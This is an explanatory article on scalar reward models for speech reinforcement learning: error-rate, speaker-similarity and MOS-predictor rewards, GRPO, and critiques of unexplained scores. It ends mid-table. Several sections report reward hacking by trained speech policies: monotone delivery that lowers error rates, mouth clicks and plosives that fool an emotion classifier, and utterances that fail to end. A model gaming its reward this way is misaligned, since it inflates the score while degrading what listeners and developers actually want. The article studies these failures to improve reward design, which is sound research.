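# Black-box scalar rewards in speech reinforcement learning

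## How a reward score trains a speech model

Speech reinforcement learning is a method for training programs that produce speech. The program generates several versions of an utterance, a second program scores each version, and a training algorithm then makes the high-scoring versions more likely. Researchers call the program being trained the policy, because it assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and they call the scoring program a reward model if it is also trained. The score is usually one number per utterance, called a scalar reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniSRM* that a number with no reasons attached can bias the training and make it inconsistent. Whether it does depends on what the numbers measure and how the algorithm uses them.

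A text-to-speech (TTS) system turns written text into audio. Many systems also take a short recording of a person and produce speech in that person's voice, which is called voice cloning. *F5R-TTS* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of system. An autoregressive system works much like a language model. A codec compresses audio into a sequence of discrete tokens, the model predicts such tokens one after another, and the codec turns them back into sound. A flow-matching system starts from random noise and reshapes all of it in parallel, over several steps, into a spectrogram, which is a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment.

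Spoken dialogue models generate both the words and the delivery of a reply to the user, and either can be wrong. Wang and colleagues score a dialogue turn on whether it matches the intent of the conversation, keeps the same voice, fits the earlier turns, conveys a suitable emotion and sounds natural.

A reward can score any speech the model produces, whether or not it matches a recording. Ordinary supervised training instead pairs each text with a recording and adjusts the model until that recording becomes likely, even though a sentence has no single correct recording. A speaker can stress any word in "I never said that", rush it or draw it out, and a listener may accept every one of these readings, but the training data will typically hold just one. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) gives a related reason for using rewards, which is that the automatic metrics of supervised training miss naturalness,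 expressiveness and speaker similarity. Reinforcement learning also needs only the score, without a formula for how each small change in the audio would affect it. *SwanVoice* (2026) could therefore use a speech recogniser as a source of reward without differentiating through it.

### What the usual rewards measure

Developers mostly build the reward from existing models. *TTS-1 Technical Report* and *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) both describe combining a speech recogniser, a speaker-verification model and a predictor of listener ratings.

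The recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and a program compares the transcript with the text that the system was supposed to speak. Word error rate (WER) is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the intended text. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the transcript reads "the cat sat on a big mat", there is one substitution and one insertion, so the WER is 2/6, or about 0.33. Character error rate (CER) applies the same count to characters; *FlowTTS-GRPO* uses it for Chinese and WER for English. Despite the name, neither is a true percentage. Insertions can push the value above 1, as *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) notes, for instance when a system carries on babbling after the sentence has ended.

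Word error rate (WER) must be converted into a reward that rises as errors fall. Sun and colleagues use 1 − WER. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) uses 1 − WER/2, limited to the range 0 to 1. *SwanVoice* uses the exponential of the negative error rate, counting errors in speech sounds instead of words. An error rate of 0.5 therefore earns a reward of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.61, respectively.

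These rates measure whether another program can recover the text, which depends on how that program spells it. A Japanese kanji can have several readings, so a transcript may show the right character even when the voice used the wrong reading. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) replaced the ordinary transcript with one in kana, the script that spells out sounds. Training on the resulting CER cut reading errors on the tested kanji by about 26% compared with training on ordinary CER. In either script, a flat or hurried delivery affects the error rate only if it causes the recogniser to make mistakes.

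Speaker similarity (SIM) measures how closely the generated voice matches the reference voice. A speaker encoder turns each recording into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and is trained to place recordings of the same person close together. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the generated clip and the reference, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It responds to timbre, so a clip in the right voice can score well even if the words are wrong.

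Listener ratings are meant to cover the rest. In a listening test, people rate each clip as excellent (5), good (4), fair (3), poor (2) or bad (1), and the average is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Four ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give a MOS of 4.0. Listeners and procedures differ between tests, so *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats absolute values from different datasets as not directly comparable. Scores from objective models are also called MOS. ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* was written largely to distinguish these from listening-test scores, and it gives the two kinds separate identifiers.

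Reinforcement learning nearly always uses scores predicted by a model, because there are too few human listeners to rate the speech. *M5-TTS* (2026) generates 256 utterances per training batch, so listeners would have to rate 256,000 clips over a thousand batches.

UTMOS is one of the best-known predictors. Saeki, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *UTMOS*, trained it for the main track of a prediction contest on 4,974 clips, mostly synthetic English speech, with eight ratings per clip. The waveform passes through wav2vec 2.0, a network that had already learned general features of speech from unlabelled audio. Further layers score each short frame of sound, and the clip's score is the average over its frames. The contest entry combined many models, but according to *SAMOS* (2024) the version in wide use is a single network without the entry's phoneme component. On the contest's test clips, that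 version's scores had a rank correlation with listeners' scores of 0.88 for single clips and 0.94 for averages over each TTS system.

Those clips came from the same listening test as the training data. Cao and colleagues later took pairs of clips with different MOS values and counted how often UTMOS gave the better-rated clip the higher score. It did so for 86.7% of pairs from the collection that supplied its training data, but for only 60.8% of pairs from a 2023 collection of French speech, converted singing and noisy recordings. Random guessing would be right for 50% of pairs.

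Reddy, Gopal and Cutler built DNSMOS at Microsoft to rank noise suppressors, the programs that remove background noise from recordings (*DNSMOS P.835*, 2021). They trained it on about 30,000 clips (75 hours) of noisy and cleaned-up speech. It scores the speech itself, the background noise and the overall impression, and *FlowTTS-GRPO* uses only the overall score as its reward. That score's correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.98 when averaged for each suppressor and 0.82 for single clips. The single-clip figure is the relevant one because reinforcement learning rewards single clips, but it was measured on noise suppression, a different task from generating speech. Some of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in human ratings, since two listening tests on the same clips correlated at only about 0.7 to 0.8.

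### One step of GRPO

Most of this work trains models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm for language models that solve mathematical problems. Researchers have since applied it to models that generate images, video and sound, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers on such uses.

A training step begins with a prompt, which for a TTS system is a text and perhaps a reference voice. The policy generates a group of outputs for it, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and eight in *M5-TTS*. The outputs must differ, and the algorithm needs the probability of each one. An autoregressive model meets both conditions because it samples its tokens from probabilities it computes. A flow-matching model normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise and assigns no probabilities along the way. Sun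 and colleagues therefore changed the last layer of theirs to predict the mean and variance of a normal distribution at each step of the path, so that the program can sample from it.

Next, the reward model scores every output. If a clip gets several scores, developers usually combine them into one number. For example, the first of the two GRPO stages in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* adds 0.7 times the recogniser reward to 0.3 times the similarity reward.

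GRPO then converts each reward r into an advantage A, which expresses how far the output lies above or below its own group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a policy generates four clips of the same sentence, and a predictor of listener ratings scores them 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6. The mean is 3.3. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.20, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.224.

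| Clip | Reward | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 3.2 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 3.4 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 3.6 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

(Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which shrinks the advantages to ±1.16 and ±0.39.) The advantages don't depend on the absolute level of the scores. If the clips had scored 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6, the advantages would be identical, and clip 1 would still count as a failure. The advantages also don't depend on how widely the scores are spread, which matters when the scores in a group are nearly equal.

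GRPO uses the group's mean reward to estimate how much reward to expect. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which GRPO is based on, trains a separate value model to make this estimate, and that model is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO avoids the memory and computation the value model requires.

The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. In the basic version, every token of an output receives the same advantage. If a clip has one mispronounced word but a high overall score, the update therefore reinforces the mispronounced word as strongly as the rest of the clip.

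To keep a single step from changing the policy too much, GRPO divides each token's new probability by its probability under the policy that generated the group, and limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the objective gives no further credit for raising a token's probability by more than 20% in a good clip or lowering it by more than 20% in a bad one.

That band limits one step, but many small steps can still add up to a large change in the policy. GRPO therefore subtracts a penalty for drift from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each token it equals x − ln x − 1, where x is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The penalty is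 zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If a token is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty is about 0.19. A coefficient, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.01 in *M5-TTS*, sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the KL penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it has seen, so the penalty keeps the policy close to them. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, training on kana CER without a KL penalty led to severely elongated output, and adding the penalty suppressed most of the elongation.

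Sun and colleagues pretrained a flow-matching system on 7,226 hours of Mandarin speech, then ran GRPO for 1,100 updates on 100 of those hours, with a weighted sum of 1 − WER and speaker similarity as the reward. Compared with the same model before GRPO, WER on the general test set fell from 2.01% to 1.48%, a relative reduction of about 26%, and similarity rose from 0.689 to 0.730. (Their headline figure, a 29.5% relative reduction in WER, uses the unmodified F5-TTS system as its baseline.) On tongue twisters and other hard texts, WER fell from 11.48% to 10.63%, a relative reduction of about 7%. The evaluation used a different recogniser and speaker encoder from the training, so the policy had not merely adapted to the quirks of the ones it was trained with. But the evaluation measured the same two qualities as the reward, and Sun and colleagues report no listening test.

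As an alternative to this loop, Rafailov and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a policy on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen reference model, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

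### Scalar, semi-scalar and generative reward models

GRPO can use any number as a reward, however it was produced. Cao and colleagues compare three ways to generate it, all built on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as input.

A scalar reward model takes a clip and returns only a score, such as 3.4. Cao and colleagues train such models in two ways. The first minimises the squared difference between the score and the clip's actual MOS. The second uses pairs of clips and the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that listeners prefer the higher-scoring clip. A difference of one point corresponds to 73%, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. UTMOS also returns only a score, though Cao and colleagues list it separately as a MOS predictor.

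A semi-scalar reward model first writes a description of the clip, such as "Faint hiss, no dropouts, rather flat intonation", and then produces a score, such as 3.4 (both again invented). Cao and colleagues created the descriptions in the training data by prompting Gemini-2.5-Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, to cover noise, distortion, continuity and naturalness. An extra output layer, the reward head, computes the score after the reward model has written the description, so the score is not part of the text.

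A generative reward model writes its score as text, like the rest of its output. The one Cao and colleagues built compares two clips on the same four qualities, then gives each clip a whole-number score from 1 to 10. In an invented example, it might write, "Clip 1 has a faint hiss but a natural rhythm, clip 2 is clean but breaks off mid-word; final scores 7 and 5." The model learned this format from comparisons written by Gemini-2.5-Pro. Cao and colleagues then trained it further with GRPO, this time with the reward model as the policy and a reward that depended on whether it had scored the better-rated clip higher. UniSRM is also generative. For a pair of clips, it writes scores and short explanations for each quality before naming the better clip. For a single clip, it ends with seven scores from 1 to 5, including one for overall quality.

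## What the complaint about unexplained scores says

In the introduction to *UniSRM*, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026, Wang and colleagues object that the usual rewards (word error rate, speaker similarity and UTMOS) each capture one aspect of speech, so none of them can judge an utterance as a whole. They add that developers tend to treat these metrics as black boxes that return a number without an explanation, and that this lack of transparency "may introduce bias and inconsistency into the optimization process". The paper does not define bias or inconsistency. Bias most naturally means a systematic gap between the reward and listeners' judgments, which averaging repeated scores would not remove. Inconsistency means variation in the score for the same clip, or for equally good clips, caused by chance, the order of presentation, the scale or the context.

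The claim is a hypothesis that *UniSRM* does not test. The experiments measure how often reward models agree with reference judgments of speech. None of them involves training a speech generator, either on UniSRM's scores or on the metrics that Wang and colleagues criticise, so they cannot show that opacity has biased training.

*GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026), which comes from work on a spoken assistant at Meta, makes a similar complaint about predictors of listener ratings. It argues that naturalness depends on expressiveness, intonation, pacing and more, and that a single network that has to compress all of these into one score often generalises poorly to new kinds of speech. Its scores then make an unreliable reward. Shen and colleagues trained a speech model with their own reward model, but they compared it with the same model before reinforcement learning, not with one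 trained on an unexplained score.

Other researchers complain that developers learn too little from a score. *REAL* (Song, Lian et al., 2026) points out that a single score for an utterance doesn't show where the speech departs from human delivery or which sounds drove the judgment. *CoTTAGE* (Lin, Hsu et al., 2026) is about programs that generate general audio, such as sound effects, from a text description. It finds that a score alone gives developers little help in diagnosing a model's failures. This could be true even if the score did no harm in training.

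### Four properties under one name

The phrase "black-box scalar reward" conflates four properties. The reward is a single number, it measures one aspect of speech, nobody can follow how it is computed, and it comes without written reasons. Actual rewards often have only some of these properties.

CER is a single number with no written reasons, but its computation is mostly open to view. If the transcript has a wrong character, anyone can see which one raised the score and listen to that moment in the clip. Only the recogniser is opaque, since nobody can say why it got the character wrong. CER's weakness is that it measures only one aspect of speech, and being able to trace the score doesn't help with that. Song and colleagues tested the rule of always preferring the clip with the lower CER on 207 pairs of Chinese clips from four strong TTS systems. It picked the listeners' favourite in only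 6.76% of pairs. Choosing at random would get 50%, so most of the misses were presumably ties. The average CER was 1.27%, which leaves many pairs with no difference in CER.

UTMOS gives a single score without explaining it. It is less clear how many aspects of speech the score measures. Wang and colleagues list UTMOS among the single-aspect metrics, whereas Shen and colleagues object that such predictors combine too many aspects into one score. The second description fits better because UTMOS was trained on overall ratings. A listener may rate a clip lower for noise, an odd rhythm or a slurred word, so the score mixes these in proportions that nobody chose.

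An opaque score can still be more accurate than a transparent one. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) checked how often various scores were higher for the clip that listeners preferred. On SOMOS, a collection of synthetic speech from 200 systems, this was true of UTMOS for 66.7% of pairs, compared with 55.7% for the standard deviation of the pitch, which anyone can compute and verify. On speech from four commercial systems with few audible defects, both were close to chance, at 51.0% and 50.3%.

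Splitting a score into parts doesn't explain it either. The reward in *TTS-1 Technical Report* combines word error rate, speaker similarity and DNSMOS. A developer can look at the three values separately, but the DNSMOS value is as opaque as it would be alone. Audiobox-Aesthetics, which Lin and colleagues use as a baseline, predicts four scores for a clip: production quality, production complexity, content enjoyment and content usefulness. The scores come without reasons, so a developer can't tell from a low enjoyment score what is wrong with the clip, much as with a low UTMOS score. Four scores may also miss what matters to listeners. In the two collections of audio for which Lin and colleagues gathered ratings, none of the four correlated above 0.34 with listeners' ratings of overall quality.

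GSRM, by contrast, writes reasons and rates several aspects of a reply, but Shen and colleagues then average the ratings, with equal weights, into one reward for GRPO. A reply rated 5 for intonation and 1 for pacing therefore gets the same reward as one rated 3 for both, if their other ratings are equal.

In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) also turn reasons into a single number. Their system uses video of a speaker's face to help remove noise from a recording of their speech, and they want to train it with something better than "black-box numerical optimization". SALMONN, an audio language model, describes a clip in words. In one example, it called the noisy recording "distorted and muffled" and the cleaned-up version "clear and easy to understand". A second model rates the sentiment of the description from 1 to 5. The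 reward is this rating minus the rating for the output of the system before reinforcement learning.

The sentiment model receives only the description, not the clip, so the description determines the score. GSRM has both the audio and its own text available when it writes its ratings, so its text may not fully determine them. But the sentiment model's step from description to rating is still opaque, because a neural network determines how much "muffled" lowers the rating. Scoring from descriptions also loses information, since two clips with the same description get the same rating. Chen and colleagues report that SALMONN tends to repeat stock phrases, which may hide subtle differences in quality.

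| Reward | Scores before combination | Aspects measured | Traceable by a person? | Written reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CER | One | One | Yes, except for the recogniser | No |
| UTMOS | One | Several, in unknown proportions | No | No |
| Combined reward in *TTS-1 Technical Report* | Three | Several | In part | No |
| GSRM | Several | Several | The averaging, but not the ratings | Yes |
| Description and sentiment rating (Chen and colleagues) | One | Several, in unknown proportions | The description, but not its rating | Yes |

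All five rewards reach the training algorithm as one number per output, so the number of values it receives cannot distinguish a good reward from a bad one. Otherwise, GSRM would have the same defect as UTMOS.

### From opacity to a bad reward

Put as an argument, the complaint has five premises:

1. Reinforcement learning makes the policy better at whatever the reward measures, including the reward's mistakes.
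2. The usual rewards measure one aspect of speech or mix several in unknown proportions.
3. They give no account of a score, so developers cannot tell a deserved score from a mistaken one.
4. The mistakes therefore enter the training as bias and inconsistency.
5. A reward model that scores named aspects and states its reasons makes fewer mistakes, or at least exposes them.

If these premises hold, developers should train on explained rewards. There is direct evidence that policies learn a reward's mistakes. When Asonitis and colleagues trained a TTS model on a single predictor's score, that score rose towards its maximum while independent judges and human listeners rated the speech lower. In the same study, an equally weighted combination of several unexplained scores resisted this kind of reward hacking. Combining scores addresses the premise about coverage, because it measures more things,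 but it does not address the premise about explanation.

The weak step in the argument is the one from opacity to mistakes. Opacity makes errors harder to find, but saying that a lack of transparency "introduces" bias suggests that it creates them. If UTMOS rates a slightly hissy clip half a point too high, the score would still be wrong if the program added a paragraph of justification.

The training algorithm also has no use for the paragraph. Leaving aside the clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO changes the policy in the direction

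Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(oᵢ)

where oᵢ is the i-th output in the group, Aᵢ is its advantage, and ∇ log π(oᵢ) is the change in the policy's parameters that would make this output more likely. The advantage depends only on the rewards, so the rationale appears nowhere in the formula. The policy changes in exactly the same way whether the scores come with careful reasons, with nonsense or with nothing. PPO also works from the reward alone, and DPO uses only the fact that one output was preferred to another.

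An explanation can therefore make the score more accurate or steadier, let the algorithm treat different parts of an output differently, or show developers a fault they can repair.

### What each kind of help would require

Writing reasons first may improve the accuracy of the score that follows. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a reward model that has just written "pause in the middle of a word" may well give a lower score. Reasons written after the score cannot have this effect. Reasons written first can bring the score closer to the one listeners would give even if they are not faithful.

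Testing whether written reasons improve a reward model requires two models with the same base and training data, only one of which writes reasons. Shen and colleagues made this comparison for a version of GSRM that judges transcripts, and the model with reasoning did better. But the training labels came from another language model, and both models worked from transcripts, not audio. The ablations in *UniSRM*, which remove parts of the training method, don't answer the question because every variant still writes reasons. They test whether it helps to reward the separate dimension scores as well as the final verdict.

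GRPO also needs a reward model that can rank similar clips accurately. The algorithm compares several versions of one reply from the same policy (four per prompt in Shen and colleagues' training run), and these may sound much alike. A reward model's scores can correlate well with listeners' ratings across clips of widely varying quality and still put four similar clips in the wrong order.

A fixed list of aspects is supposed to make scores steadier by holding the reward model to the same criteria every time. But writing a rationale also adds variation. A network such as UTMOS gives the same file the same score on every run, whereas a generative reward model usually samples its words at random, and different words can lead to a different score. Lin and colleagues draw eight rationales per clip during training and treat the spread of the resulting scores as a measure of uncertainty. Shen and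 colleagues average up to 16 judgments of each clip, and found that GSRM's agreement with human raters rose with the number of judgments, mostly between one and four. Part of this improvement from averaging may only undo the noise that sampling added. A fair test would score the same clips repeatedly with and without written reasons, using equal numbers of judgments and presenting any pairs in both orders, though even steady scores can be biased.

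Assigning credit to parts of an output requires a different training algorithm, because basic GRPO gives every token in a clip the same advantage. At 25 tokens per second, a mispronounced word lasting 0.4 seconds takes up ten of the 125 tokens in a five-second clip, and it gets the same advantage as the other 115. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a form of the same problem without presenting it as a problem. Its TTS model turns noise into speech over many steps, and the only reward is the UTMOS score of the finished clip, with zero for every step before the last.

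A reward model that located the bad word would let the algorithm penalise that word's ten tokens and reinforce the rest. GSRM's written evidence is often specific enough to suggest that this is possible. In one example it traces uneven pacing to the long vowels in "bath" and "bed", but the averaged reward then applies to the whole reply. REAL goes further by tying its observations to time spans in the audio, though Song and colleagues have used it only to judge speech, not to train a generator. The decisive experiment would train one policy on located judgments and another on the same judge's overall scores. The located judgments could be time-stamped scores without a written rationale. The text comparison used to compute CER, for example, already shows which characters are wrong.

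Helping developers see faults is the only benefit that doesn't depend on the algorithm. A developer who reads repeated praise for "calm, unhurried delivery" in the reward model's rationales might notice that the policy has begun to drag its words, and change the reward or stop the run. Good evidence of this benefit would be a case in which developers found and fixed a fault by reading rationales, ideally one they had missed when they had only the scores.

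There are other ways to find such faults. Switching to kana transcripts for Japanese corrected a flaw that anyone can find by comparing the ordinary transcripts with the sound. Experiments can also reveal blind spots in scores that come with no explanation. Asonitis and colleagues altered 500 clean clips in known ways and checked whether the predictors still scored the originals higher. They did so 99.8% of the time when the clips had loud background noise added, but only 56.6% of the time when the speed was changed by 6%.

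Whether a rationale is faithful matters a great deal to developers, but not to the algorithm. Song and colleagues warn that the explanations used to train reward models often come from a single speech-understanding model. The dataset includes an explanation if its verdict matches the listeners' preference, without a separate check of its description of the sound. An explanation that picks the right clip because of a hiss that isn't there would therefore be included, and a reward model trained on such examples could send developers looking for a fault in the wrong place.

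## How a single score biases training

Reward bias, the systematic gap between a reward and listeners' judgments, has a simple formula. For a clip x, let r(x) be the mean of many scores from the reward model and q(x) the mean rating from many listeners, converted to the same scale. The reward bias for that clip is

b(x) = r(x) − q(x)

A bias that is equal for all clips is harmless in GRPO, because the advantages don't depend on the absolute level of the scores. The trouble starts when the bias varies between clips of the same text. Suppose listeners prefer clip B to clip A. The reward will still favour A if

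b(A) − b(B) > q(B) − q(A)

so the difference in bias has to exceed the listeners' preference for B. If B is only slightly better, a small difference is enough.

Bias is a property of the reward, while reward hacking happens during training, when the reward rises but the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines a reward as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If the policy can assign any probabilities, only a constant reward or a rescaled copy of the true reward meets this condition.

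*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is easier to apply. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy. Hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. For speech, the base policy is the model before reinforcement learning, and the true reward is the listeners' judgment. This definition is stricter than the usual one because it doesn't count unchanged quality as hacking.

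A reward can be biased because it leaves out an aspect of speech that listeners care about, or because it credits a cue that they don't value or value only up to a point. To tell these faults apart, researchers can change one property of a recording and check whether the score and the listeners' rating change together. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to predictors of listener ratings and found both faults. Errors of prosody (rhythm, stress and intonation) lowered listeners' ratings sharply, but none of the predictors responded to them. The predictors' scores also depended strongly on the average pitch of the voice, which had no such effect on listeners. A policy trained on one of these predictors could therefore gain reward by shifting a voice's pitch, and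 might lose none by getting the intonation wrong.

### A flat reading and a lively one

Leaving an aspect of speech out of the reward does the most harm when that aspect conflicts with something the reward measures. Suppose the reward is 1 − CER, and a policy reads a sentence twice, once flatly and once with expression. If the recogniser makes slightly more mistakes on the expressive version, that version gets a lower reward.

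| Reading | CER | Reward | Advantage | Listener rating | Advantage if the rating were the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1% | 0.99 | +1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Lively | 3% | 0.97 | −1 | 4.2 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the flat reading gets an advantage of +1 and the lively one gets −1. GRPO then raises the probability of the flat reading, which listeners dislike. In a group of two, any gap in CER, however small, produces advantages of +1 and −1. If the reward also included the listener rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.05 would be enough to reverse the result.

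Even though it prefers the worse clip, 1 − CER can still be a reasonable proxy at the start of training. If the group also includes a garbled reading with a CER of 40% and a listener rating of 1.5, the reward's correlation with the ratings across the three clips is 0.75. The advantages are −1.41 for the garbled reading, +0.76 for the flat one and +0.65 for the lively one, so GRPO suppresses the garbled speech and reinforces the other two almost equally. As garbled readings become rare, more groups contain only clear speech, and small differences in CER determine the advantages. The correlation that justified the reward has then broken down, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

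### Monotone speech from a recogniser's reward

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, knew that CER was a limited reward. They objected that it misses prosody and fluency, ignores how confident the recogniser was, and often gives the same value to clips of different quality. To get a finer signal, they added the recogniser's negative log-likelihood (NLL) for the correct text:

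NLL = −Σ log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

Here yₙ is the n-th token of the correct text, and P is the probability that the recogniser assigns to it, given the audio x and the tokens before it. The NLL is low if the recogniser finds the correct text likely throughout. Liu, Hu and colleagues converted both measures to a scale from 0 to 1 and combined them in a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low:

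R_CER = 1 − tanh(3 × CER)

R_NLL = exp(−NLL / 3)

R = 1 / (0.6 / R_CER + 0.4 / R_NLL)

The second term, R_NLL, added information: in most of the roughly 8,000 clips examined, R_CER was exactly 1 while R_NLL still varied. But both terms measure how easily a recogniser recovers the text, so the reward still doesn't measure prosody directly.

Liu, Hu and colleagues trained two TTS systems on this reward, using 4,000 sentences and a KL coefficient of 0.1. For CosyVoice2, CER in Korean fell from 8.58% to 6.16%, and listeners rated the speech as more natural in all four languages tested, with the English MOS rising from 4.22 to 4.43. For Llasa-1B, CER in Chinese fell from 7.73% to 1.30%, but listeners' naturalness ratings did not improve significantly. They left the reasons for this difference to future work.

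*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, from the South Korean company Channel Corporation, applied the same formula with the same weights to a Korean version of Llasa-1B. The company's researchers had trained this base model on 36,000 hours of Korean speech and then on 18 hours of one woman's side of call-centre conversations. They ran GRPO on 1.6 million text prompts. Afterwards, 27 people cast 596 blind votes between pairs of clips from different systems. The texts came from 50 real call-centre utterances. An Elo rating summarises such votes. Under the usual Elo formula, a system rated 400 points above another should win ten comparisons out of eleven.

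| System | CER | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.90% | 1150.1 |
| GRPO on CER and NLL | 2.20% | 753.7 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 878.7 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1096.5 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190.1 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064.2 |

GRPO produced the lowest CER and the lowest Elo rating of all the systems compared, including three commercial services. Its Elo gap to the base model implies that listeners would choose the base model about 91% of the time. This is reward hacking even by the strict definition. Adding speaker similarity to the reward did not help, because the policy then often failed to end its utterances.

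The researchers describe the GRPO speech as nearly monotone and support this with a plot of pitch values. The votes are stronger evidence that quality fell, but they don't show why listeners disliked the speech. The plot is less conclusive because, according to its title, the pitch values were standardised within each utterance, which removes differences in how widely the pitch varies.

The two studies used the same reward and got very different results. The Korean run used 400 times as many prompts, and its paper gives no KL coefficient, so the policy may have drifted much further. Its base model also made few errors, which would leave little for the reward to improve except by flattening the delivery. A low error rate can't be the whole explanation, because CosyVoice2 had a CER of only 1.41% in Chinese and still improved. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

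To address the collapse, the Korean researchers used DPO on human preferences. In each of three rounds, the current model generated new pairs of clips, people marked the better clip in 200 pairs, and the model trained on those choices. The first round started from the base model rather than the monotone one, so the experiment shows that training on preferences can avoid the collapse, but not that it can reverse it. Only the model from the second round beat the base model, and its lead of 40 points corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. With so few votes per system and no reported margins of error, that lead could be due to chance.

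Other researchers have observed the same conflict between accuracy and expression. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for getting the words right typically produces flat speech. In *HPRO* (2026), a system for emotional speech had its lowest word error rate (WER), 3.80%, when trained without the emotion rewards, but its speech then lacked expression. When it was trained without the content rewards instead, WER rose to 13.61%.

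Accuracy rewards seem less harmful when the policy has less control over delivery. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) trained a model that cleans up existing recordings, where the speaker has already supplied the prosody. With word error rate (WER) as the only reward, the model's Elo rating rose from 1476 before reinforcement learning to 1541. The evidence is mixed, though, because the WER-trained model won only 40% of its direct comparisons with the original.

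### Rewarded clicks and pauses

A reward model can also favor sounds that listeners don't want. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) trained CosyVoice2 to express emotions, using a reward from a network that classifies the emotion in a clip. The policy learned to add mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t"), which raised the reward without making the emotion more convincing.

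Their starting point was differentiable reward optimization (DiffRO). GRPO learns only from the scores of finished clips. DiffRO passes the speech tokens to the reward model in a form that allows calculus, so a program can compute how each small change in the tokens would affect the reward:

∇R = (∂R/∂τ) · (∂τ/∂θ)

where τ is the sequence of speech tokens and θ stands for the policy's parameters. This makes training efficient, but it also gives the policy precise directions for exploiting any mistake in the reward model.

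Wang, Gao and colleagues kept this training method and repaired the reward model. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 Mandarin clips from one male speaker, each with a human label for anger, happiness, sadness, surprise or fear. Three forms of regularisation, meaning constraints that discourage a model from relying on accidental features of its training data, shaped the fine-tuning:

1. Label smoothing makes the reward model less certain. The target for an angry clip is normally 1 for anger and 0 for the other four emotions. Smoothing changes these values to 0.92 and 0.02. Since the policy's reward is the negative of the classification loss, smoothing on its own means that pushing the predicted probability of anger above 0.92 no longer pays.
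2. Energy-adaptive mixup overlays part of one clip on another. The program picks a second clip at random, cuts out a segment at most half as long as the first clip, adjusts its energy and adds it at a random position. The loss then combines both labels, (1 − λ) × loss for the first + λ × loss for the second, where λ depends on the segment's length and energy. A brief sound should therefore change the verdict only slightly, which is what a defence against clicks requires.
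3. Adversarial training protects the model against small distortions. The program takes the network's internal representation of a clip, calculates which small change would increase the loss fastest, and applies that change. It then computes the loss again on the altered version and adds half of it to the original loss.

The policy then trains on the repaired model the same way as before. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the results on 50 utterances.

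| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO, original reward model | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
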